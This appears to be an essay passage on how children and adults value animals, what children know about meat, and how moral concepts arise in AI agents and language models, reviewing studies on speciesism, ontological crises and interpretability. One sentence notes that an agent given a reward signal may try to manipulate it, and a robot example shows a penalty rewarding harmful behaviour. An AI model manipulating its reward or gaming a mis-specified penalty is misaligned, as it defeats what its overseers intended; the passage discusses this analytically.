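In the boat study, children and adults both valued dogs above pigs. But adults distinguish more sharply than children do between how well people should treat the two animals. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, questioned 479 people in the UK. Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Participants sorted pictures, including one of a farm animal, as food, pets or objects. They also said how well people ought to treat various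 animals and how okay it is to eat them.

| | Aged 9–11 | Aged 18–21 | Aged 29–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted the farm animal as food, not a pet | 51% | 67% | 80% |
| How well people should treat dogs (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| How well people should treat pigs (1 to 5) | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |
| How okay it is to eat animals (1 to 6) | 3.35 | 4.21 | 4.06 |

Concern for dogs was the same at every age, so adults haven't stopped caring about animals in general. The main difference is that they rate pigs a little lower than children do. Their average for pigs was still 4.17 out of 5, which suggests they give pigs some moral standing. The students gave the lowest rating, so concern doesn't fall steadily with age. Children distinguished between species too, and thought people should treat chimpanzees better than pigs, and pigs better than rats.

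Adults who sorted the farm animal as food were more accepting of eating animals and scored higher on a questionnaire about speciesism. The researchers found no such links among children, and conclude that calling an animal food doesn't yet carry moral weight at that age. The questionnaire results are fairly convincing support for this, with a correlation of 0.25 among adults and about zero among children. The conclusion is less convincing for views on how people should treat pigs, where the children's correlation (−0.18) was as large as the adults' (−0.16) and was probably unreliable only because there were a third as many children.

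In *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives*, Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza (2021) studied what makes an animal matter to people. They tested 241 English children aged 6 to 10 and 152 adults. Participants rated creatures from dolphins to worms on seven qualities: how much pain they would feel if kicked, how clever, dangerous and ugly they are, how similar they are to the participant, how impressive their abilities are, and how good they would taste. Participants then imagined that all the animals had a fatal disease, and put 19 cards, including one of a human, in the order in which they would hand out the medicine. The researchers could then use participants' own ratings to see which qualities went with higher priority for the medicine.

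McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* that children gave less weight than adults to whether an animal was good to eat. This is to the children's credit, since tasting good doesn't make an animal's death any less bad for the animal.

Children give animals less priority as they grow up, but their moral concern does not simply narrow. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) asked children aged 4 to 10 how much they cared about a range of beings and things. The total amount of concern did not change with age, but older children excluded fewer of them entirely. Five-year-olds put more animals among those they cared about most, while ten-year-olds put more people there and ranked animals lower.

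### What children know about animals and meat

Overestimating what animals can think and feel does not seem to explain why children rank animals higher than adults do. In the boat study, children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever people, dogs and pigs are, and of how much they can feel pain, sadness and fear. Both groups put people first, dogs second and pigs third. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza also cite research in which children aged 6 to 13 credited dogs and chimpanzees with richer minds than cows and frogs. If anything, young children have trouble with the idea that animals can feel, which ought to make them care less about animals.

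Many young children don't know that meat comes from animals. In *Children are unsuspecting meat eaters*, Hahn, Gillogly and Bradford (2021) asked 176 American children aged 4 to 7 to put pictures of food into a furry box if the food came from animals, or a leafy one if it came from plants. Of these children, 41% put bacon in the leafy box, 40% hot dogs, 38% chicken nuggets and 36% hamburgers.

The number of children who didn't know was probably higher, since a child who guesses has an even chance of picking the right box. If every wrong answer about bacon was a guess, about as many children guessed correctly, so about 82% didn't know. But 47% thought that French fries came from animals, so children's confusion about food isn't limited to meat. Four- and five-year-olds did no better than chance on any of the four meats above, while six- and seven-year-olds did better than chance on every food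 except fries.

The same children sorted other pictures, putting things that were okay to eat into a plastic mouth and the rest into a bin. Most put the cow (77%), the pig (73%) and the chicken (66%) in the bin. Hahn and colleagues count these answers as mistakes, but the instructions were ambiguous. The experimenter described the mouth both as the place for things that are "OK to eat" and as the place for things that people eat. A child who put the cow in the bin might not have known that people eat cows, or might have known it and disapproved. She might also have thought that it isn't okay to eat a cow while it is alive.

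Even the six- and seven-year-olds mostly sorted the cow and the pig as not OK to eat, although they were fairly good at identifying where hamburgers come from. They may not have realized that eating a hamburger means eating a cow. Hahn and colleagues point out that a child who hears that hamburgers come from cows could suppose that cows produce hamburgers the way trees produce apples. In earlier interviews, some children who knew that meat was animal flesh thought it came from animals that had died naturally. English has separate words for pork and pigs, and many parents avoid talking about where meat comes from, partly because they worry that their children will refuse to eat it.

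A six-year-old who eats ham and wants to save pigs may therefore be consistent. She cares about pigs but doesn't know that somebody killed one on purpose to make the ham. The interesting question is how she responds when she learns this.

### Children who give up meat

For *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, Hussar and Harris (2009) interviewed 48 American children aged 6 to 10. Sixteen had become vegetarian although their families ate meat, 16 were vegetarians from vegetarian families, and 16 ate meat. Each child named a meat they didn't eat and explained why. All the children who had chosen to be vegetarian mentioned animals suffering or dying, compared with seven of those from vegetarian families. None of the meat eaters did, and most talked about taste.

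This contrast is weaker than it looks. The meat eaters were explaining why they avoided one food, and a boy who hates sausages will say that they taste horrible. His answer doesn't show whether he knows how farmers treat pigs, or whether he cares. Hussar and Harris didn't measure what any of the children believed about animals, so the vegetarians may have known more, cared more, or both. Some of the vegetarians said they had never seen how farms and slaughterhouses work, and had learned about it from other people, particularly other children. They believed what they were told and changed what they ate because of it, which is how a stable commitment should work.

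The vegetarian children judged other people surprisingly mildly for eating meat. They rated a story character who ate a roast beef sandwich about the same as one who coloured a picture purple. A second study, with 55 children, helps explain this. All the children, including those who ate meat, thought it very bad for someone to eat meat after giving it up for the animals' sake, less bad after giving it up for personal reasons, and fine if they had never given it up. Vegetarian children thought it would be very bad if they themselves ate meat.

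The vegetarian children's judgments don't fit Turiel's criteria for a moral wrong. The children cited harm to the animal but thought the duty not to eat meat bound only people who had taken it on, much as most of the Hindu children in Gujarat thought that Masood could eat beef. They were probably condemning the breaking of a promise in part. But that can't have been their only objection, since they judged people more harshly for breaking a promise made for the animals' sake.

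Many more children consider giving up meat than do it. In *Early Attempts to Stop Eating Meat*, McGuire, Sabet and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,063 people in the UK aged 18 to 26. Almost half (48.5%) remembered thinking about stopping while they were growing up, and half of those did stop, some for only days and others permanently. In a longer survey of 461 people who had thought about stopping, they first considered it at about eleven and a half on average. Their parents' support was the best predictor of whether they stopped.

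Nearly 90% of those who stopped eating meat later ate it again. They mostly cited taste, health, convenience or the influence of family and friends, and fewer than one in ten said they had changed their minds about the moral arguments. Many seem to have kept their concern for animals but let other things outweigh it, much as the youngest children did with fairness when they shared stickers. However, the figures are rough and rely on adults' memories of childhood. In the first survey, a quarter of those who had stopped said they had done so permanently, which is hard to reconcile with nearly 90% going back.

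### Why adults rank animals lower

Children and adults may differ in their concern for animals because adults know something about minds that children don't. If so, children should attribute richer minds to animals than adults do, and the difference in concern should disappear when both groups have the same information. The ratings in the boat study are evidence against the first prediction, although a four-point scale is a crude measure of cleverness.

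Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested the second. They told 152 children aged 6 to 10 and 155 adults in the United States and Spain about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. The clever ones could talk, solve puzzles and plan ahead, and the others could not. All the people and monkeys felt pain and emotion equally. Participants then chose which sinking boat to save. In the table, −1 means everybody saved the person, 1 means everybody saved the monkey, and 0 means no preference overall.

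| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally unclever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

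Intelligence clearly matters to adults, who favoured the person much less when the monkey was a genius. But adults still favoured people far more than children did when the person and the monkey were equally intelligent and could suffer equally, so different beliefs about minds can't explain most of the difference between the age groups. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews similar evidence that adults give humans more protection even when those humans can no longer suffer.

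The children's averages near zero could also have come from random answers. Spanish adults reliably saved five less clever people rather than one clever person, but Spanish children did not, so some of the children may not have been weighing the options carefully. Their clear preference for the genius monkey shows that they weren't all guessing. When one person faced five monkeys, the difference between children and adults was no longer reliable.

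Wilks and colleagues think that adolescents adopt a social norm, the belief that humans are special. City children meet animals mostly as pets and cartoon characters, and may only later notice how many ways adults use them. Children could learn this norm from adults, as they learn other norms, without learning anything new about pigs. If this explanation is right, the change should come earlier where children see animals slaughtered and be weaker where vegetarianism is common. It should also follow local customs about which animals to eat. Americans, for instance, treat horsemeat as taboo, while people in Belgium and Japan eat it.

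The norm explanation fits the finding that adults favour people even over monkeys, which they don't eat. But the main comparisons between children and adults come from the United States, Spain, Poland and the UK, which are too alike to test how much local custom matters. Children's choices between boats also hardly changed between the ages of five and nine, which is odd if they learn the norm from the adults around them, who already put people first. Wilks and colleagues could reply that the norm is hard to notice until children learn what happens to farm animals.

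People may instead adjust their beliefs to excuse a habit, as parents who spank may also do. Someone who likes bacon and dislikes cruelty can ease the conflict by deciding that pigs don't feel much. If so, people should play down the minds of the animals they eat, and children who don't know what bacon is should have nothing to excuse. Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned adults to eat beef or nuts. Those who ate beef then expressed less moral concern for animals and thought animals less capable of suffering. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that eating meat can change beliefs as well as the other way round.

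A need to excuse eating meat would also explain why the adults in the UK thought less of pigs than the children did, but no less of dogs. It can't easily explain why adults put people so far above dogs and monkeys. And if meat eaters generally convince themselves that pigs have little intelligence or feeling, the adults in the boat study should have rated pigs' minds lower than the children did, but they didn't.

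Adults may use other excuses. McGuire, Bagus and colleagues asked 289 people in the UK why it is okay or not okay to eat animals. Children aged 9 to 11 were more likely than adolescents and adults to be opposed or undecided, and relied less on the arguments that eating meat is natural or that humane slaughter makes it acceptable. An adult who says eating meat is natural could be making an excuse or repeating a norm she learned as a teenager and has never had reason to doubt.

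Researchers could tell these explanations apart by following children from before they learn about slaughter until some years afterwards. If excuses explain most of the decline in concern, concern for pigs should fall among children who go on eating them and hold steady among those who stop. If norms explain most of it, concern for pigs should fall in both groups, and so should concern for animals that nobody around them eats.

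## Value concepts in artificial learning systems

A girl who learns that ham comes from pigs has to work out how her concern for pigs applies to eating ham. Programmers face a similar problem when they define a machine's goal in terms of its model of the world and the machine then learns a better model. The new model may contain nothing that matches the terms of the goal.

### When a goal no longer fits

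In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. It uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of its actions. Its goal often takes the form of a utility function, which gives every state in the model a number, higher for better states. If the agent switches to a more accurate model with different states, the old function gives those states no numbers, and the agent can't plan until it has some. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem, called an ontological crisis. One of its examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a steady temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or sharply defined, its new model may not include atoms at all.

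Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal by something that stays the same when the model changes, such as a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for what people want to happen in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. He prefers to translate the old utility function into the new model.

His procedure matches each new state with the old states it most resembles, and expresses the match as probabilities. If φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *o*, then the utility of the new state is a weighted average:

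U_new(*s*) = the sum, over all old states *o*, of φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

To find the probabilities, he uses simple models in which each action moves the world from one state to another, and each state produces certain sensor readings. A good match should let either model stand in for the other. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what moving left would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction and for the sensor readings. A computer search adjusts the match in small steps to reduce the total error. The match depends only on how the states are connected and which readings they produce, so the states' names make no difference.

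De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It starts with a model in which the corridor has four places, then discovers that there are five. The best of ten searches gave this match:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
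| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end. As one would expect, the translation gives the new right end a utility of 1 and every other place 0.

Suppose the programmer had wanted the agent at old place 3 instead. New place 4 then has a utility of 1, and new place 3 has a utility of 0.496. But if the programmer meant "third from the left", new place 3 should have a utility of 1 and new place 4 a utility of 0. If she meant "next to the right end", the values should be reversed. An agent that thought both meanings equally likely should value the two places equally, but this one doesn't. It already knows exactly where it is and how long the corridor is, so it would need to know why she wanted it there rather than more about the corridor.

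De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He adds that humans also go through ontological crises, and that programmers should find out how they resolve them. Children are an obvious group to study. A girl who used to think that "hurting" meant bruises and scraped knees has to decide whether a boy who is sad but has no bruises has been hurt. Like the new place 3 in de Blanc's example, he resembles an injured child in some ways and an unharmed one in others. Unlike de Blanc's procedure, the girl may be able to ask what was bad about bruises and notice that sadness is bad for the same reason.

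### Hitting and hurting

A goal can also go wrong because the facts change, even if the agent's concepts don't. Suppose a robot looks after animals and can either hit or stroke them. A trainer could deduct a point either whenever the robot hits an animal or whenever an animal suffers. Let *p* be the chance that hitting an animal makes it suffer, and *q* the chance that stroking it does.

A robot penalised for hitting loses one point for a blow and none for a stroke, whatever the animal is like. A robot penalised for hurting loses, on average, *p* points for a blow and *q* for a stroke. For ordinary animals, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the two penalties are identical and both teach the robot to stroke. However long we watched it with these animals, we couldn't tell which penalty its trainer had used. For the backwards dax from the noncanonical experiments, *p* is 0 and *q* is 1. The robot penalised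 for hitting still loses fewer points by stroking, which now makes the animal suffer, while the robot penalised for hurting loses fewer points by hitting.

However, penalizing a robot for hurting animals doesn't guarantee that it will avoid hurting them. A robot that has only learned a habit of stroking will keep stroking until it has lost enough points. To change sooner, it needs a model of what its actions do, so that it can use a new fact about daxes to work out a different action. (Three-year-olds had trouble with a similar step in the dax experiment.) Rare exceptions also do little to correct the habit. If stroking hurts one animal in a thousand, a robot that strokes every animal loses an average of only a thousandth of a point per animal, and its trainer would probably be satisfied with it.

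The two goals also have opposite weaknesses. "Don't hit" works poorly with new facts but well with new concepts, because an arm movement is easy to recognize in almost any model of the world. "Don't hurt" works well with new facts, but a better theory of what suffering is, or of which creatures can suffer, could leave it undefined. Most of the preschoolers in the dax experiment judged by "don't hurt", which helps when the facts about an animal are unusual but means they will have to decide whether insults and fishhooks count as hurting.

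### Inferring a rule from a few examples

Adults object to particular acts, and a child has to work out the general rule. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, partly explain how children do this with the size principle, which also plays a role in word learning. Under this principle, if several hypotheses fit the evidence and one is contained in another, the smaller one is more probable.

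In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), the philosopher Joshua May gives an example with dice. A friend owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could produce this result, but it would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided one. The result is about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one, since (10/6)¹² is about 460. If she has one die of each size and picked at random, the chance that she is rolling the six-sided one is about 83%.

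Nichols uses the principle to explain why people think most rules forbid causing something but not letting it happen. Adults mostly correct children for what they did, and seldom for what they failed to prevent. If the rules covered both, this pattern would be a coincidence, like the low rolls.

The size principle alone does not explain why most preschoolers accepted hitting a dax that enjoyed it. Suppose there are five equally common ways to hurt someone, and a child hears adults condemn three acts, all of them blows. If the rule is "don't hit", every example has to be a blow, but if the rule is "don't hurt", the chance of three blows in a row is 1 in 125. She should therefore conclude that the rule is about hitting. Preschoolers have presumably heard adults object to biting and hair-pulling too, and a single scolding for biting rules out "only hitting is forbidden". But the size principle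 would still favour a list of forbidden acts over a general rule against hurting, because the list covers fewer acts. To arrive at the general rule, a child must also start out thinking that rules are unlikely to be lists.

Learners' expectations before they see any evidence therefore matter a great deal. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) discuss an earlier finding that one example of somebody deliberately causing an outcome was enough for people to infer that the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it. One example is weak evidence for that distinction, so the participants must have expected such a rule already. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation needn't be innate, since most of the rules people have learned have this form.

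Young children don't always reason as the account predicts. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir showed 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8 violations of an unfamiliar rule in one of two unfamiliar groups, and asked whom the rule covered. Adults and children aged seven and eight took into account how the examples had come about. Five- and six-year-olds generally thought the rule covered everyone, whatever the evidence. They may have started with a stronger expectation that rules bind everyone, or they may not have done anything like this calculation.

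### Inferring how much someone cares

A learner needs more than a rule when people's interests conflict. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child could work out from a few of other people's choices whose welfare those people care about, and how much.

In the model, each person gives weight to six principles, which concern oneself, one's relatives, one's group, all people, those one exchanges favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community. How much somebody counts is mainly the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to them. A cousin, for example, counts both as a relative and as a person. To calculate the value of an action, the model multiplies the welfare it brings to each person by how much that person counts, then adds up the results.

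People don't always choose the most valuable action, so the model assumes that the probability of choosing action *a* is proportional to e raised to the power β × value(*a*), where a larger β means a more consistent chooser. This gives the likelihood, which is how probable an observed choice would be if the person had certain weights. The prior is how probable the learner thinks those weights are before seeing the choice, and the model uses a bell curve around the average weights in the person's group. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1.

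Suppose Lena watches her uncle decide whether to give two sweets to her brother or three sweets to a boy he has never met. Each sweet is worth one unit of welfare, and her uncle gets nothing either way, so his concern for himself doesn't matter here. To keep the sum short, Lena considers only two possibilities:

- He puts family first, with a weight of 0.75 on relatives and 0.25 on all people. Her brother counts 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the stranger counts 0.25. The sweets are worth 2 × 1 = 2 if her brother gets them and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 if the stranger does.
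- He is impartial, with all his weight on people in general. Both boys count 1, so the sweets are worth 2 if her brother gets them and 3 if the stranger does.

With β set to 1, an uncle who puts family first would choose her brother with probability e²/(e² + e^0.75), or 0.78. An impartial uncle would do so with probability e²/(e² + e³), or 0.27. So each time he gives her brother the sweets, the odds that he puts family first go up by a factor of 0.78/0.27, or about 2.9.

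| Times he chooses her brother | Belief that he puts family first, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 74% | 42% |
| 2 | 89% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 86% |

Lena might start from 20% if most people she knows are impartial. After three choices her starting point hardly matters, and she can predict how her uncle will treat a cousin she has never met. The full model considers many possible weights and estimates each person's weights and the group's average together. In a simulation with twenty people in two groups, a learner who mostly watched relatives and its own group soon worked out their weights but stayed unsure about the other group's.

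Lena can know what her uncle values without valuing it herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people adopt the values of those they care about and also adjust their principles to fit their own attachments. For example, if Lena grows fond of one child from a group she had ignored, she may come to give more weight to the whole group, even if she has learned nothing new about what harms people.

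The model takes for granted much of what children have to learn. It assumes that the learner knows how each action affects everybody's welfare, and that the person choosing sees those effects the same way. A learner like this watching a father spank his son would conclude that the father doesn't care much about the boy, when he may care a lot and believe that spanking helps. The model also doesn't explain how anyone comes to count sadness as a loss of welfare, or pigs among those whose welfare matters. It is a good account of how a child might learn someone's weights once she shares that person's concepts and knows their factual beliefs.

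### What drives a language model's moral answers

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train this "base" model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Nobody writes a utility function for the model, so if it ends up with anything like a moral concept, researchers have to look for it inside the model.

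Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the components that produce moral answers are specific to morality. The moral/conventional task raises a similar question about children. They studied 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, using 227 pairs of short phrases such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked what kind of standard separated the phrases in each pair. The standard was moral in 80 pairs. In 107 it was prudence, etiquette, taste or good reasoning, as with greeting or avoiding the host of a party. The other 40 pairs involved no judgment of anyone's conduct.

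The researchers studied attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a sentence to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards words like "good" and "right". They had already picked ten heads in each model that stood out on a separate set of moral phrases.

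These heads contributed just as much to the effect for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms when the sentence ended in "is morally", and 0.90 times when it ended in plain "is". When the sentence included "morally", disabling the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others. On 400 moral scenarios from another team's test, disabling them removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

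The heads aren't limited to norms either. When the word "morally" was left out, their share was just as large for phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which involve luck but no good or bad conduct. The heads seem to help a model label something as good or bad, especially when a person is involved.

The models can still distinguish moral matters from matters of manners. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as the human raters for 81% to 92% of the phrases, compared with 20% by chance. Information about which standard applies had a small influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models where the researchers could test this, interfering with that information weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% and other preferences less or not at all.

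These models may still have Turiel's distinction. Researchers find it in children by asking about permission, which Liga and colleagues didn't do. Their result concerns how a model judges something good or bad, and a child might well use one set of abilities for that too.

They also compared phrases that differ only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. Each of the 14 models judged these with and without the word "morally", making 28 comparisons. In 11 of them, the model reacted reliably more strongly when the danger was to someone else, and no comparison showed the reverse. The answers therefore depend to some extent on who gets hurt, though the other 17 comparisons showed no reliable difference.

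### How the moral concepts relate to each other

Other researchers have looked for moral concepts as directions in a language model's internal state. At each point in a sentence, this state is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can think of as a position in space. If sentences about cruelty tend to lie further in one direction than similar neutral sentences, that is a direction for cruelty. Both studies below use moral foundations theory, developed by Haidt and others, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

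Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found directions for six such concerns (the sixth is liberty) in three small base models. The cosine between two directions measures how similar they are, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. In the main model, the moral directions averaged 0.26, so the concepts were distinct but had something in common. Six non-moral concepts, including verb tense and formality, averaged only 0.013. What the moral concepts share might be moral or just emotional, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than sentences in the past tense. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't rule out the emotional explanation.

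He also measured the directions during training. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The later fall is weak evidence that one moral concept was splitting into six, because it was small and simple tests could already distinguish each kind of moral sentence from neutral ones about 97% of the time by step 5,000. It is therefore a weak parallel to the change in children, whose judgments of moral and conventional offences become less alike with age.

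Some stories were dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient a painkiller, so care conflicts with authority. If the model represented this as care plus authority, the direction for such dilemmas should lie mostly in the plane of those two directions. More surprisingly than the earlier results, on average only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two concerns, compared with about 4% for pairs of concerns it didn't involve. The rest may represent the conflict itself, or it may reflect other features the stories share, such as a hospital setting.

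In larger models, moral concerns are also distinguishable from social norms. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and the further-trained version of each. They used short scenarios to derive a direction for each of five moral concerns, with breaches of social convention as a comparison, and tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, every direction separated moral posts from the social-norm baseline. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so some were slight.

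Further training changed these patterns but did not create them. For example, it made care stand out more in one Llama model and made all five concerns stand out less in one Qwen model. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state along one of the directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 cases.

This doesn't conflict with what Liga and colleagues found. A model can represent a matter as moral and still use general-purpose components to classify it as good or bad. Yu and colleagues also suggest that their results support the view that human morality consists of several distinct concerns rather than only harm. That seems premature, because people use different words for disloyalty and cruelty, and a system that predicts words would have to distinguish them even if everyone who wrote about them objected to both only because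 of the harm they cause.

### Why the answers sound so mature

Kohlberg put reasoning from abstract principles at the top of his scale, in stages 5 and 6. Most adults don't reach these stages, but language models nearly always do. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the runaway trolley and Kohlberg's story about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models then assigned each of the more than 600 responses to a stage.

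| Stage | Language models | Human adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Larger models scored only slightly higher. Average scores ranged from 5.00 to 6.00, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. The small models weren't at lower stages, which suggests that models don't go through Kohlberg's stages as they become more capable.

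Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that the models learn to sound mature during training after the base stage, when raters reward answers that mention rights and dignity. They call this "moral ventriloquism". Their evidence is weak. The type of training had no significant overall effect on scores. They cite the lower score of a model specialized for writing code, which should have had less of this moral training, but it scored 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models, including a similarly sized general-purpose model from the same family.

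A simpler explanation is that the models learned such language from their original training text. Philosophers, judges and journalists write more about moral dilemmas than young children do, and textbooks print sample answers to the story of the stolen drug. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same dilemmas to base models, which have been trained only on that text. The scores may also be too high, because language models with similar training graded the answers.

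Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers classed as typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues see this as a failure to reason consistently. But Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices, because people at any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug. It is hard to see how a choice alone could belong to stage 3 or 4.

Sounding mature is also weak evidence that a model's answers depend on the facts. To test this, researchers could tell a model about an animal that enjoys being hit and suffers when stroked. Whether the model condemns the stroking is a better test than whether it accepts the hitting, because a model that accepts the hitting might only be going along with the prompt, while hardly any text about pets would teach it to condemn stroking. Researchers could also train a model on many invented articles about the animal that don't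 mention right and wrong, then check whether its moral answers change to match.

### What children go through and language models don't

In Turiel's account, a child starts to discover that hitting is wrong by watching another child cry. A language model learns from text, which Yu and colleagues see as an advantage for research because it lets them ask whether moral concepts can form from language alone, without a body or social interaction. They think their results suggest that this is possible. But the people who wrote the text had bodies and had met victims. A model may have inherited distinctions that others worked out by hurting and being hurt, so its success doesn't show that a child could learn them without seeing anyone cry.

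A language model also has no peers with whom to work out what is fair, as Piaget thought children do. The people who rate its answers are more like parents than playmates. The model usually has nothing to lose, either. When its answer is that a child should give away two of her four stickers, we should compare it with the answers of the four-year-olds who only had to say what was fair, not with the choices of those who had to hand over the stickers.

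Attachments can also change people's values, as in the model of moral learning by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. May describes how many Americans came to accept gay people after a daughter, friend or colleague whom they already loved or respected came out. They found they couldn't approve of that person's relationship while condemning other gay relationships. A language model can learn from text that people reason like this, but it has no daughter whose happiness could make it reconsider its own values.

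The text also contains adult morality from the start. Unlike a four-year-old, a model may process law reviews alongside nursery rhymes, so we have little reason to expect it to pick up moral concepts in the order that children do. The text probably also includes descriptions of the psychologists' experiments. If a model generates the answer that the pajamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them, it may be reproducing Turiel's findings. Researchers need new stories to rule this out.

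How much these differences matter depends on how children learn. If children mainly work out morality from what happens to victims, as Turiel thinks, language models lack the most important source of moral learning. Nichols thinks children mainly learn rules from what adults tell them, and if so, models get more of this instruction than any child. May suggests that it would count against Nichols's account if artificial systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them. Today's language models don't test this, because they get more moral argument in training than any child hears in a lifetime. A fairer test would train a model only on the kind of speech that small children hear, and then ask it about the examples of the swing and the pajamas.
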